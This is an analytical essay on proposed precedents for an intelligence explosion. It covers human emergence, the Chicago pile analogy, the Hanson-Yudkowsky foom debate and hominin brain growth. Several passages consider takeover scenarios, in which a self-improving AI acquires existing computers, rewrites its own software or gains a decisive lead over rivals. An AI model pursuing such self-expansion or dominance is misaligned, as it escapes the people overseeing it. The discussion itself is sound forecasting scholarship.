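# Human emergence and other proposed precedents for an intelligence explosion

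## What an intelligence explosion is and what a precedent could show

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones, until machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. Writers on the subject call the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it a takeoff. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, but nobody has yet observed a takeoff, so forecasters have looked for precedents. They have proposed the emergence of humans, the origin of life, the arrival of farming and of industry, Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and sudden jumps in particular technologies.

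The proposed precedents have little in common. Which of them is relevant depends on what one thinks would drive an intelligence explosion, and accounts of this have become more exact since the 1960s.

### Good's argument and its missing premise

The idea is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and in 1959 the statistician I. J. Good wrote of setting a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) lists both remarks in a timeline of early arguments. The most quoted version is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could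 design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which resembles the neural networks used in today's AI.

The claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs a further assumption, because even if a machine can design a better machine, later improvements could be smaller. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies that assumption in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI at the human level, AI above the most intelligent human, and AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. To get from the second level to the third, he relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

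If the thesis holds and every generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence after n generations is 1.1 to the power n times the starting level, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. Chalmers also gives an example in which the thesis fails, where a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence then levels off about 21 per cent above where it began (1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …), however many generations follow. Both series start with the same 10 per cent step, so an observer who sees AI improve AI once learns very little about which series is under way.

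Besides diminishing returns, the thesis could fail because there is a ceiling on intelligence not far above the human level, or because intelligence is a poor guide to skill at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers also concedes that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will fail on some rescaled version of it, such as its logarithm. The same problem arises in chess. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Elo ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, so the same progress in chess programs is linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

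Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Turing, who designed a computer, from an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024) makes two replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and both seem right. The first is that this is a single data point from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The second is that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still much worse at designing computers.

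Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. He also stresses that bottlenecks limit progress. If programmers speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time without limit and cannot speed up the rest, the whole algorithm runs only ten times faster. These are serious obstacles, but the drug figures come from a world in which the researchers' brains stayed the same while the problems got harder. Thorstad replies that the problems themselves get harder, so artificial researchers would face the same difficulty. No doubt they would, but the outcome depends on whether they would improve faster than the problems get harder, and a record of researchers who did not improve cannot settle that.

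### Returns on reinvestment and the Chicago pile

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence one gains by using intelligence to improve intelligence. An AI might work on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. Each improvement would let it do more thinking, which it could use to make further improvements. How much each round adds is then a more interesting question than whether the loop exists.

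His illustration is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom gives off more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Adding bricks raised k, because a neutron then had more chances to hit uranium before it escaped. Inserting rods covered in cadmium foil, which absorbs neutrons, lowered k.

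On 2 December 1942 the team pulled a rod out of the pile in six-inch steps. At each step the neutron level rose and then steadied. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later.

The value of k was 1.0006. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were delayed, because they came from the later breakdown of fission products rather than from fission itself. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which appear at once, k was 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the delayed ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

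So the same k can give a doubling time of two minutes or a tenth of a second. When k is 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations (ln 2 divided by ln 1.0006). In the actual pile, delayed neutrons stretched the average generation to about a tenth of a second, but with prompt neutrons alone it would have been under a ten-thousandth of a second. Speed depends on the time per cycle as well as the gain per cycle, and Ord argues that people who model intelligence explosions have neglected this generation time. For AI, it varies enormously between feedback loops. A new chip-making technology can take decades and a better way of training models takes months, while an AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds.

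An intelligence explosion does not require infinite growth in finite time. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff considered AI researchers running on computers that double in speed every two years of the researchers' own time. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next six months, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically separate from an intelligence explosion, since a mind could get faster without getting cleverer. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, likewise reserves "singularity" for an infinite change in finite time and uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. Ord proves that when improvement comes in discrete cycles, infinite growth in finite time requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero, which he thinks very unlikely. He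 finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replace human researchers, settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually level off at some ceiling. That would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense used here, provided the ceiling is high enough.

Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he chose the pile only as a simple process to start from, and that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. He also notes that a capable AI might work around an obstacle, whereas bricks do not try to push the cadmium rod back out. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, but nobody has a comparable theory of thinking. Yudkowsky uses terms from the pile to describe three scenarios, which he presents as points on a spectrum.

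If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". On this view, most problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gets back only something like log(w). If w is a million, the return is about 13.8 (using natural logarithms), and adding it to the investment changes the next return only in the fifth decimal place. In this scenario, people can build an artificial equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, but it is not worth the money because the easy discoveries have already been made.

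A k slightly above 1 produces "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as people reinvest what they discover, and moving some of the thinking from brains to chips need not change that pattern. In this view, no single AI matters much compared with an economy of billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes the view, roughly and without confirmation, to the economist Robin Hanson. Even so, growth could be very fast, since Hanson estimated that the world economy's new doubling time would be between a month and a year.

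In an "intelligence explosion" in the strict sense, k is far above 1 on quick returns, which correspond to the prompt neutrons. An AI makes large gains by rewriting its own software or getting hold of existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky defends this scenario, arguing partly that an AI could use its gains to make its own brain bigger or faster, which humans have never been able to do with the gains from farming or science.

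### Five things a precedent might show

A historical event could provide evidence about an intelligence explosion in at least five ways, and an event that is informative in one way may be useless in the others.

A precedent might show that an intelligence explosion is possible. A single case is enough for this, and it need not resemble AI in its timing or causes. Chalmers uses evolution this way. He argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. This argument only covers intelligence up to the human level. Other evidence is needed to tell whether intelligence can go far beyond that.

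A precedent might show how fast a takeoff would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and "fast" if it lasts minutes to days. These labels don't specify what to time, and in 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Researchers can apply the test to history by checking whether output doubled in 4n years before it first doubled in n years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports only two apparent cases where it did not, both before 3000 BC. By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff.

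"Slow" is a misleading word for some takeoffs that pass Christiano's test. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI grows from about 1 per cent of total output to half, and the economy about doubles, or slightly more than doubles if ordinary human growth is included. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI goes from about 1 per cent of the economy to three-quarters of it in five years.

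A precedent might also show whether a takeoff would be discontinuous, meaning that it would jump well above the past trend on the same measure. Progress can be fast without being discontinuous. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted a smooth transition of about three years from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Smooth progress would give some warning to people tracking the right measure, but possibly not much time to respond.

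An intelligence explosion might put one project far ahead of everyone else, which people in this debate call a local takeoff, or its gains might spread across the economy. Good (1962) thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. The faster capability grows, the larger the lead a given head start provides. A project three months ahead of its rival is about 9 per cent more capable if capability doubles every two years, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month. A fast takeoff need not be local, though, since rivals can copy methods or buy the same hardware, so a precedent for speed is not automatically a precedent for concentration.

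The last question is what sets the process off. Yudkowsky lists several candidates. Researchers might have a basic insight that lets an AI redesign more of its own workings. A population of self-modifying programs might go through small cascades of improvement until one cascade fails to level off. Or somebody might apply an unprecedented amount of computing power to methods that already work. Forecasters would want to know the threshold for AI if past transitions depended on crossing one, but looking for a threshold would be a mistake if those transitions came from slow accumulation.

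### The form of an argument from precedent

Nearly every argument from these events has the same form: event A had property X, AI resembles A in the respects that produced X, and therefore AI will have X. People dispute the first premise because the evidence on early humans or ancient economies is poor, but most of the dispute is about the second. That premise is a claim about what caused X, so a general resemblance between AI and A is not enough to support it.

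World population is an example of how the second premise can fail even when the first is sound. By the middle of the twentieth century, population had been growing faster than exponentially. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which, as Thorstad recounts, population would become infinite by 2026 if that kind of growth continued. The model fitted past data well, but the conditions behind the growth did not last, and demographers now expect population to level off at around 11 billion.

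For the biological precedents, the second premise usually compares AI development with natural selection. Organisms differ in heritable traits, some traits lead to more surviving descendants, and those traits become more common. Yudkowsky classes this as an optimisation process, meaning a process that searches for things that score high on some criterion, in this case reproduction. Human engineering is similar in that it is also an optimisation process. But natural selection differs greatly from engineering because it cannot plan and is slow. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day. Whether such differences matter depends on which property X is being discussed.

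Some forecasters try to make predictions without a theory of causes. Psychologists have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture the shopping in detail, which makes them more optimistic. Forecasting from how similar cases turned out is called the outside view, and the set of similar cases is the reference class. Hanson takes the outside view of AI, using past shifts to faster economic growth as his reference class, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil uses Moore's law. Last year's shopping is an obvious reference class for this year's, but choosing one for AI requires a judgement about which similarities matter, so the forecast still depends on the second premise. Yudkowsky also doubts that the method can support a forecast about something so different from the cases it is based on.

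## Yudkowsky's use of human emergence and his doubts about it

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued at length on their shared blog about what an intelligence explosion should be compared with. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and some of the comments ("foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself). By Hanson's account, they agreed that machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century, and that long-term historical trends were suggestive but weak evidence. Their largest disagreement was over whether a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning. Hanson put the chance of this below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

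Hanson and Yudkowsky both counted the emergence of humans among the great transitions of the past. Hanson placed it in a series that also included farming and industry. Yudkowsky placed it in a much smaller group, and he doubted that anyone could learn much about AI even from that group.

### Which events Yudkowsky counted

Yudkowsky's choice of events came from a theory he sketched in June 2008. He separates an optimisation process from the things it produces. Natural selection produced cats, whose anatomy is far more complicated than the routine of mutating, recombining and reproducing that led to it. Each adaptation opens the way to others, so the products improve faster and faster while the process hardly changes. He compares this to a search that leaps from island to island although "the jumper doesn't change its legs". Science is similar, in his view, because each discovery helps with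 the next, but scientists have the same kind of brain as the first farmers.

Rarely, a product does change the process. Yudkowsky gives cells and sex as biological examples, and writing and science as weaker human ones. Much more rarely, an entirely new process starts. Natural selection began with the first molecule that copied itself, and human brains later began to accumulate designs of their own, which they passed on through language. An AI that understood and could rewrite its own code would go further than either, because it could improve the part of itself that does the improving.

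On this theory, farming and industry are minor events, and human emergence is a major one but not the only one. The number of precedents Yudkowsky counted depended on what he was discussing. Hanson had brought up Douglas Engelbart, whose team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse in 1968 and planned to use better tools to make still better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small group of self-improving AIs to take over the world when Engelbart's team had not come close. Yudkowsky replied by asking how Engelbart differed from the "two previous occasions" on which a world takeover had succeeded, and added that he did not mean farming or industry.

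A few posts later, Yudkowsky was down to one precedent, the dawn of life rather than of humans. He wrote that he would not compare self-improving AI with anything else, and that even this comparison was only about how large an event it would be. For chains of improvements in which each leads to the next, he also had one case, this time the transition from primate to human intelligence, and he warned that it was a sample of one produced by a process very unlike human thought. By 2013 he had two precedents again, writing in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that a graph of the complex order created on Earth per unit of time would have two discontinuities, one for life and one for human engineering.

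These statements are compatible because he was counting different things each time. They show how much the list of precedents depends on the property under discussion. The origin of life qualifies as the start of a new optimisation process, but it doesn't help predict what happens when one kind of mind appears among others.

Hanson thought the theory's predictions about the past did poorly. If new optimisation processes matter most, the arrival of human culture should be one of the largest jumps in growth ever, well ahead of farming and industry, but Hanson's figures put the three at a similar size. He also listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them were changes of the same kind as cells and sex, and none was a new optimisation process. He wrote that the beginning of human culture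 is hardly noticeable beside these events, though he granted that the fossil record is too poor to expect a close match.

The fossil test weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to, because he and Hanson measured different things. Hanson looked at population and the use of resources, while Yudkowsky cared about the production of designs too improbable to arise by chance. He regarded the amount of living matter as only evolution's measure of success. By his own measure, the appearance of a small population with language could be momentous even if it left very few fossils. But nobody has drawn the graph he wanted, so neither he nor Hanson could check whether it had the shape he expected.

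### The Believer and the Skeptic

Yudkowsky's best-known treatment of human emergence is *Surprised by Brains*, a comic dialogue he posted on 23 November 2008. Its two agents have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen an intelligence, not even their own. They have just noticed some hominins with language and are arguing about what these creatures might do.

The Believer thinks that brains will soon design complex machines by building on one another's work. The Skeptic takes this to mean that brains might be 50 per cent faster than natural selection. At that rate they would need another eight billion years to catch up, and the Sun will have swelled up by then. The Believer means a thousand times as fast. The Skeptic finds this outrageous and replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without designing complex machines, and that the only new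 thing about hominins is that they send each other slow signals with their vocal cords.

When the Believer cites the first replicator as a precedent for something wholly new, the Skeptic accepts the precedent but draws the opposite lesson. The Skeptic argues that everything known about optimisation comes from watching replicators evolve, which shows that optimisation takes millions of years. The Skeptic sees no reason for brains to be different, since they have so far produced hand axes, which are less impressive than a dividing cell, and adds that there must be diminishing returns. The Believer answers that brains have kept getting larger, which would be unexpected if evolution were running into diminishing returns. The Skeptic attributes this growth to sexual selection.

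Several of the Skeptic's other objections resemble objections to an intelligence explosion. The Skeptic asks how brains could build complex machinery when they cannot direct ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. "They'll think of a way," says the Believer, and the Skeptic complains that the Believer is treating brains as magic fairy dust. People raise the same objection about an AI that has no hands. The Skeptic also demands a probability that a brain the size of a planet could produce a complex new design in a day, and reacts with disbelief when the Believer says 10 per cent.

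Towards the end, the Skeptic argues that chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good as hominins at trading ideas, because they share 95 per cent of their genes. Even if chimpanzees were worse at everything, both sides could still gain through comparative advantage, with each concentrating on what it does relatively best. The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything it can offer in return is worth. The Believer can only guess why so small a difference in brains should matter so much. Learning might compound during childhood, or thinking might have a critical threshold, so that one missing part makes a large difference in ability. Or a brain might have to become powerful enough to control itself.

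The Believer attributes the speed of brains to a single cause, abstraction. Natural selection tests a design by trying it. A brain can look at a few designs, work out what they have in common and go straight to a much better one, because the merits of one design carry information about others. In the comments, a reader objected that a self-modifying AI would have to search the space of all possible programs, where no such shortcut works in general. Another pointed out that human programmers face the same space, and manage because high-level languages restrict them to a small part of it where useful programs are easier to find.

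The Believer is right about the direction of events but badly wrong about the timing. The Believer's boldest prediction is that in a billion years brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. The joke also illustrates Yudkowsky's opinion of his own method, which is that somebody who understood why brains would be faster than evolution could still have been wrong by many orders of magnitude about how much faster.

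### What he thought the analogy was worth

In a comment on the dialogue, a reader asked how it differed from the surface analogies, or arguments from resemblance, that Yudkowsky had been attacking all year. Yudkowsky agreed that it was a surface analogy and added, "If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." Another reader called it a brilliant parable that argued for possibility but had no bearing on probability, and noted that "Eli freely admits" it does not end the argument.

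Somebody asked Yudkowsky whether the spread of humans, which drove some species towards extinction while others flourished, might help people estimate how AI would affect its surroundings. He answered that he picked his analogies very carefully, using knowledge that the analogies did not contain. He wrote that AIs are not like humans and that their arrival will not be like the arrival of human intelligence. The dialogue was meant to counter "absurdity bias", the tendency to reject an idea because it sounds silly. Without hindsight, intelligence and the first replicator would have sounded silly too.

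He had said much the same in June, after setting out his theory of optimisation processes. He wrote that all of it was "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions, and that he was choosing his analogies based on beliefs he had not yet posted.

If that is so, human emergence adds little to the case for an intelligence explosion. A person with different background beliefs would choose a different analogy, and anyone deciding between the analogies would have to examine those beliefs. Hanson kept pressing this point, saying that Yudkowsky was relying on abstractions he had devised himself, which few others had adopted and nobody had tested on a range of cases.

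The dialogue works fairly well as a cure for absurdity bias. The Skeptic argues that nothing like this has ever happened, so it won't, and readers can see that this argument would have failed at least once. But that is because Yudkowsky chose a case in which the Believer was right. The Skeptic could make nearly the same argument against a Believer in perpetual motion and be correct. As another reader noticed, the choice of date also favors the Believer. The agents are talking just as humans appear, but a Believer who began predicting this when the first animal brains evolved would have been wrong for hundreds of millions of years.

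### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky's general complaint about analogies is that things do not work by resembling other things. In another essay from 2008, *Failure By Analogy*, he observes that the beads of solder on a circuit board look a bit like the beads of an abacus. This likeness is not why the board can do sums, and the board would still work if every abacus on Earth vanished.

A reader defended analogy as a source of guesses. Birds flap their wings, and flapping has something to do with flying, so the reader thought flapping wings were worth trying on a flying machine. Successful aeroplanes have wings that don't flap, but the example does support the reader's modest claim. Birds were a good place to look for ideas, though someone still had to find out which of their features kept them in the air.

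People also disagree about which past events AI should be compared to, a dispute Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". One person says that self-improving AI is obviously like the invention of agriculture. Another says that it is obviously like the emergence of human intelligence or of self-replicating life. Yudkowsky favours this view himself and cites his own posts as examples of it. A third groups it with the panic over the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012, as another great event that people expected and nobody observed. An online commenter had proposed the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which has a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky says such disputes tend to end with someone insisting on their own reference class and refusing to argue further.

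Yudkowsky also argues against collecting many cases and expecting AI to follow the most common pattern. He lists about a dozen growth records that might be relevant, and they show different patterns. Exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program linear gains in its Elo rating. The chip maker Intel invested exponentially more money and research time, and its chips improved exponentially at a higher rate than the investment. The number of scientific papers also grows exponentially, but Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He argues that all the records are true at once, and that they describe how results depend on several different inputs, including computing power, the number of researchers, the time they have and the quality of their brains. A good model would have to reproduce all the records before anybody used it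 to predict AI.

Yudkowsky has two other complaints about forecasting from reference classes. First, he argues that the method works for Christmas shopping because one year's shopping is much like the next, but an intelligence explosion would differ from farming and industry more than they differ from each other. Second, he finds the forecasts too precise, and does not believe that anyone can know the economy's next doubling time as closely as Hanson's estimate implies. He concedes that the second complaint amounts to "I don't know, so you can't know either!" and is suspect for that reason.

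### The Phillips curve and Moore's law

Yudkowsky wants people to replace reference classes with causal models, and his argument for this comes from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, a trade-off known as the Phillips curve. Governments therefore seemed able to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But in the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why the curve was a bad guide to policy.

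In the usual explanation, employers and workers expect prices to rise by, say, 2 per cent a year and agree on wages accordingly. If prices then rise by 5 per cent, labour becomes cheaper relative to the goods it produces, so employers hire more people and unemployment falls. This happens because inflation is higher than expected. After a few years, everyone expects 5 per cent and builds it into wages, so the same inflation no longer affects employment. Economists had observed the original curve while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped trying, people's expectations changed and the curve moved.

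Lucas concluded that to predict the effect of a new policy, one should model things the policy will not alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology. Yudkowsky applies this to AI, arguing that a historical growth curve may be perfectly regular and still be useless for prediction after whatever produced it changes.

To illustrate the point, he describes asking Kurzweil about a chart of Moore's law on which progress continued at the same rate even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked whether this made sense, and Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. (Yudkowsky adds that the answer was off the cuff and that Kurzweil may since have changed his mind.) But the trend came from human engineers thinking at human speed. A mind a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31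 seconds, and in 21 hours it could do as much as a human-speed mind would between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing. Yudkowsky finds it incredible that a company staffed by such minds would still need eighteen months to develop its next generation of chips. He acknowledges that physical experiments and manufacturing would hold them up, so he predicts only that progress would speed up, not by how much.

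Yudkowsky had made the same point without the economics in the 2008 debate. He divided forecasting problems into those whose parts people understand precisely, like the path of a moon rocket, those that closely resemble earlier problems, and those that are new. He would use calculation for the first kind and the outside view for the second. He recommended a "weak inside view" for the third, which means picturing the causes at work and drawing loose conclusions only where the arguments strongly favor one side. He could not think of a historical case in which this had beaten simple extrapolation when the two disagreed. That is a serious gap, because the outside view, though it may not work for AI, has at least proved more accurate in some experiments.

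Yudkowsky also asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth modes did not continue. Hanson put the probability that it would not at between a quarter and a half, which corresponds to one or two bits of surprise. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads.

### Hanson's hammer

Hanson rejected the division between surface analogies and deep causes. When Yudkowsky first argued against reasoning from resemblance, in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Hanson replied that a similarity that looks superficial to one person can look causal to another who has the right abstractions. He developed this argument in a November post, "Abstraction, Not Analogy".

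An abstraction leaves out some details in order to emphasise others, and Hanson's example is a hammer. To work out how hard it hits, one needs its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. To decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, one needs to know that it is long and conducts electricity. If a hammer and a mask have similar texture and colours, the likeness is superficial to someone packing a tool kit but is what matters to someone choosing decorations for a wall. So whether a feature is deep depends on the purpose, and an abstraction should be judged by how useful it is for that purpose. For the creation of machine minds, Hanson recommended the concepts that economists use to study innovation and growth. In those terms, he said, humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar.

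Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's examples do not involve analogy. He argued that people judge how much trouble a hammer will be to carry by picturing it in the bag, not by comparing it with other transitions in tool-carrying. Picturing the object also shows them that volume and mass are not enough to judge by, since a thin pin ten feet long has very little of either but is very awkward to carry. He contrasted two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that other people who drank it died. The other is to know what the poison does to the junction between nerves and muscles, which would allow the prediction even if nobody had ever drunk it. He also said that using the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and AI alike was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

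Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had tested his abstractions over decades on systems that grow by accumulating knowledge, and that they were not an arbitrary list of events. In a later post, which Yudkowsky quotes, he wrote, "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." He argued that new concepts are far too easy to invent and that people should first try them out on nearby matters, where evidence is plentiful.

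Hanson is right that every comparison requires abstraction. "Optimisation process" is an abstraction too, broad enough to cover both natural selection and human engineering. He is also right to want concepts that have been tested against evidence and held up. But tests support a concept only for the kinds of cases they covered. Every economy that economists have studied depended on human brains of roughly fixed ability. A growth model may have passed every test and still be no guide to an economy in which the brains improve, just as the Phillips curve fitted the data well until people's expectations of inflation changed. Hanson's advice to test new ideas on nearby cases is good for choosing between two theories of the same system, but it doesn't tell us what to do when the well-tested theory leaves out the thing that is about to change.

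Hanson's best argument about human emergence, which did not depend on any of this, is in the comments that he and Yudkowsky reprint beneath the dialogue about brains. Hanson wrote that useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another, so when the ancestors of humans evolved important improvements to the brain, chimpanzees could not get them, and the improvements could spread only if humans spread. Among humans, innovations also spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far ahead the first group to have an innovation can get. He asked what barrier would stop AI innovations from spreading in the same way.

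This is the type of causal argument Yudkowsky was asking for. It explains why the human takeover was so lopsided and addresses whether the same cause would be present with AI. Yudkowsky answered that a person cannot install an improved cortical algorithm or faster neurons, even if AIs trade such things among themselves. Hanson did not take up the point about people. He asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon reach the others, and why it would go to war with them if it could trade. He called this the key point on which everyone was waiting for Yudkowsky to make a clear argument. The human precedent cannot settle this point, because hominins and chimpanzees had no means of copying each other's brains, whereas rival AI projects can copy a great deal from each other.

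### The hominin record and his own objection

By 2013 Yudkowsky was using human emergence differently. His defense of the possibility of a very fast takeoff begins with the claim that the evolution of hominin intelligence shows no sign of diminishing returns. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained hominin, to *Homo erectus*. He calls this an incredible oversimplification and raises the worry that *Homo erectus* is a convenient stopping place because it has its own name, not because anyone measured its intelligence.

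Yudkowsky at first seems to be playing "reference class tennis" himself, by choosing a single historical curve that suits him and presenting it as evidence about AI.

But Yudkowsky is arguing against the intelligence fizzle, in which each further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more effort than the last. That claim applies to every search for better minds, including natural selection. If selection works at a steady rate and each equal gain takes ten times the effort of the previous one, then after a first gain that took two million years, the next should have taken twenty million. It took less. This argument doesn't require AI to resemble early humans, only that human evolution be a case the general claim covers and gets wrong. Yudkowsky recommends that every theory of returns on cognitive reinvestment, including his own, state what it implies about the past so that people can check.

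So his own objection doesn't apply to this limited use if the facts are as he describes them, but that requires two substantial assumptions. He assumed that natural selection for intelligence in hominins was roughly constant in strength. If it was growing instead, the later gains may have required much more selection than the elapsed time suggests, and the fizzle would be possible again. He also has to assume that the steps were of similar size, although nobody has a scale for comparing the intelligence of *Australopithecus* with that of *Homo erectus*.

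Lucas's objection applies to Yudkowsky when he goes from ruling out a fizzle to expecting a k far above 1. The hominin record shows what blind mutation achieved with brains that had to grow inside a body, from food that the body could find. Engineers work on software under quite different constraints, and Lucas warned against relying on old curves when the underlying process changes in this way. Yudkowsky would say that the change favours AI, because engineers can plan and because an AI could use its gains to improve its own speed and design, as no hominin could. He may be right, but the support for that comes from what we know about engineers and software. Early humans can't provide it, since none of them ever redesigned a brain.

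## What the growth of hominin brains says about returns on intelligence

Yudkowsky uses the hominin record to argue for acceleration as well as to rule out a fizzle. Natural selection improved hominin brains without any help from the hominins. If this steady outside pressure produced steady gains, he argues, then a mind that improves itself should speed up, because each gain makes it better at finding the next one. He calls this "folding in" the curve.

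Whether a self-improving mind would speed up depends on how its intelligence, I, grows with X, the total optimisation that has gone into it so far. Suppose that I is proportional to X. If X builds up at a constant rate, as under steady natural selection, I rises linearly. If X builds up at a rate proportional to I, because the mind is doing the work, I grows exponentially. Now suppose that I is only proportional to the square root of X, so that doubling intelligence takes four times the total optimisation. The self-improving mind's intelligence then rises linearly, because its growing ability only just keeps up with the growing difficulty. If I grows with the logarithm of X, the mind's progress slows down.

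The argument needs two curves, one for how much intelligence a given amount of optimisation produces and one for how much optimisation a given level of intelligence can do. Hominins can only provide evidence about the first. To estimate it, Yudkowsky looks at how large brains became, how quickly they grew and how mutations spread.

### Brain tissue and the Jevons paradox

The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Natural selection should divide that energy so that an extra unit yields the same gain in descendants whether it goes to the brain or, say, the immune system. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same work on 19 per cent of the body's energy. If more thinking were worth little, the brain should then shrink, and the saved energy should go to other organs. Hominin brains grew instead, so he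 concludes that better algorithms, meaning more efficient ways of processing information, made additional brain tissue more valuable.

When lamps become more efficient, people may spend more on lighting in total, because light is better value. Economists call this the Jevons paradox.

In a simple model, a brain of size B with algorithms of efficiency a does an amount of thinking aB, and each unit of tissue reduces fitness by c. If the fitness benefit of thinking is b × log(aB), the best brain size is b/c, which doesn't depend on a, so better algorithms don't change it. If the benefit is b × √(aB), the best size is ab²/4c², so doubling the efficiency doubles the brain. Returns diminish in both cases. If better algorithms made hominin brains grow, that is evidence against the logarithmic returns that the intelligence fizzle depends on, but not against more mildly diminishing returns.

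Better algorithms may not have caused the growth in hominin brains. Even with logarithmic returns, the best brain size of b/c quadruples if the burden of feeding brain tissue falls to a quarter, or if thinking becomes four times as rewarding. Anthropologists have proposed explanations of both kinds. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler suggested in 1995 that hominins could feed bigger brains because their guts had become smaller, which a richer diet would have allowed. Others point to competition with clever neighbours, or to mates who preferred clever partners, either of which would raise the reward for thinking. If changes like these caused most of the growth, we can learn little about algorithms from it.

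Yudkowsky favours algorithms over brain size as the explanation because the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection. If a fourfold enlargement had been enough to turn *Australopithecus* into a human, humans should have evolved much sooner. This assumes that food did not limit brain growth. It also fits awkwardly with his later observation in the same paper that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains with a larger prefrontal cortex and some adjustments. The two statements are compatible if small changes in wiring had large effects, but then gross anatomy is not much help in judging how much algorithms mattered.

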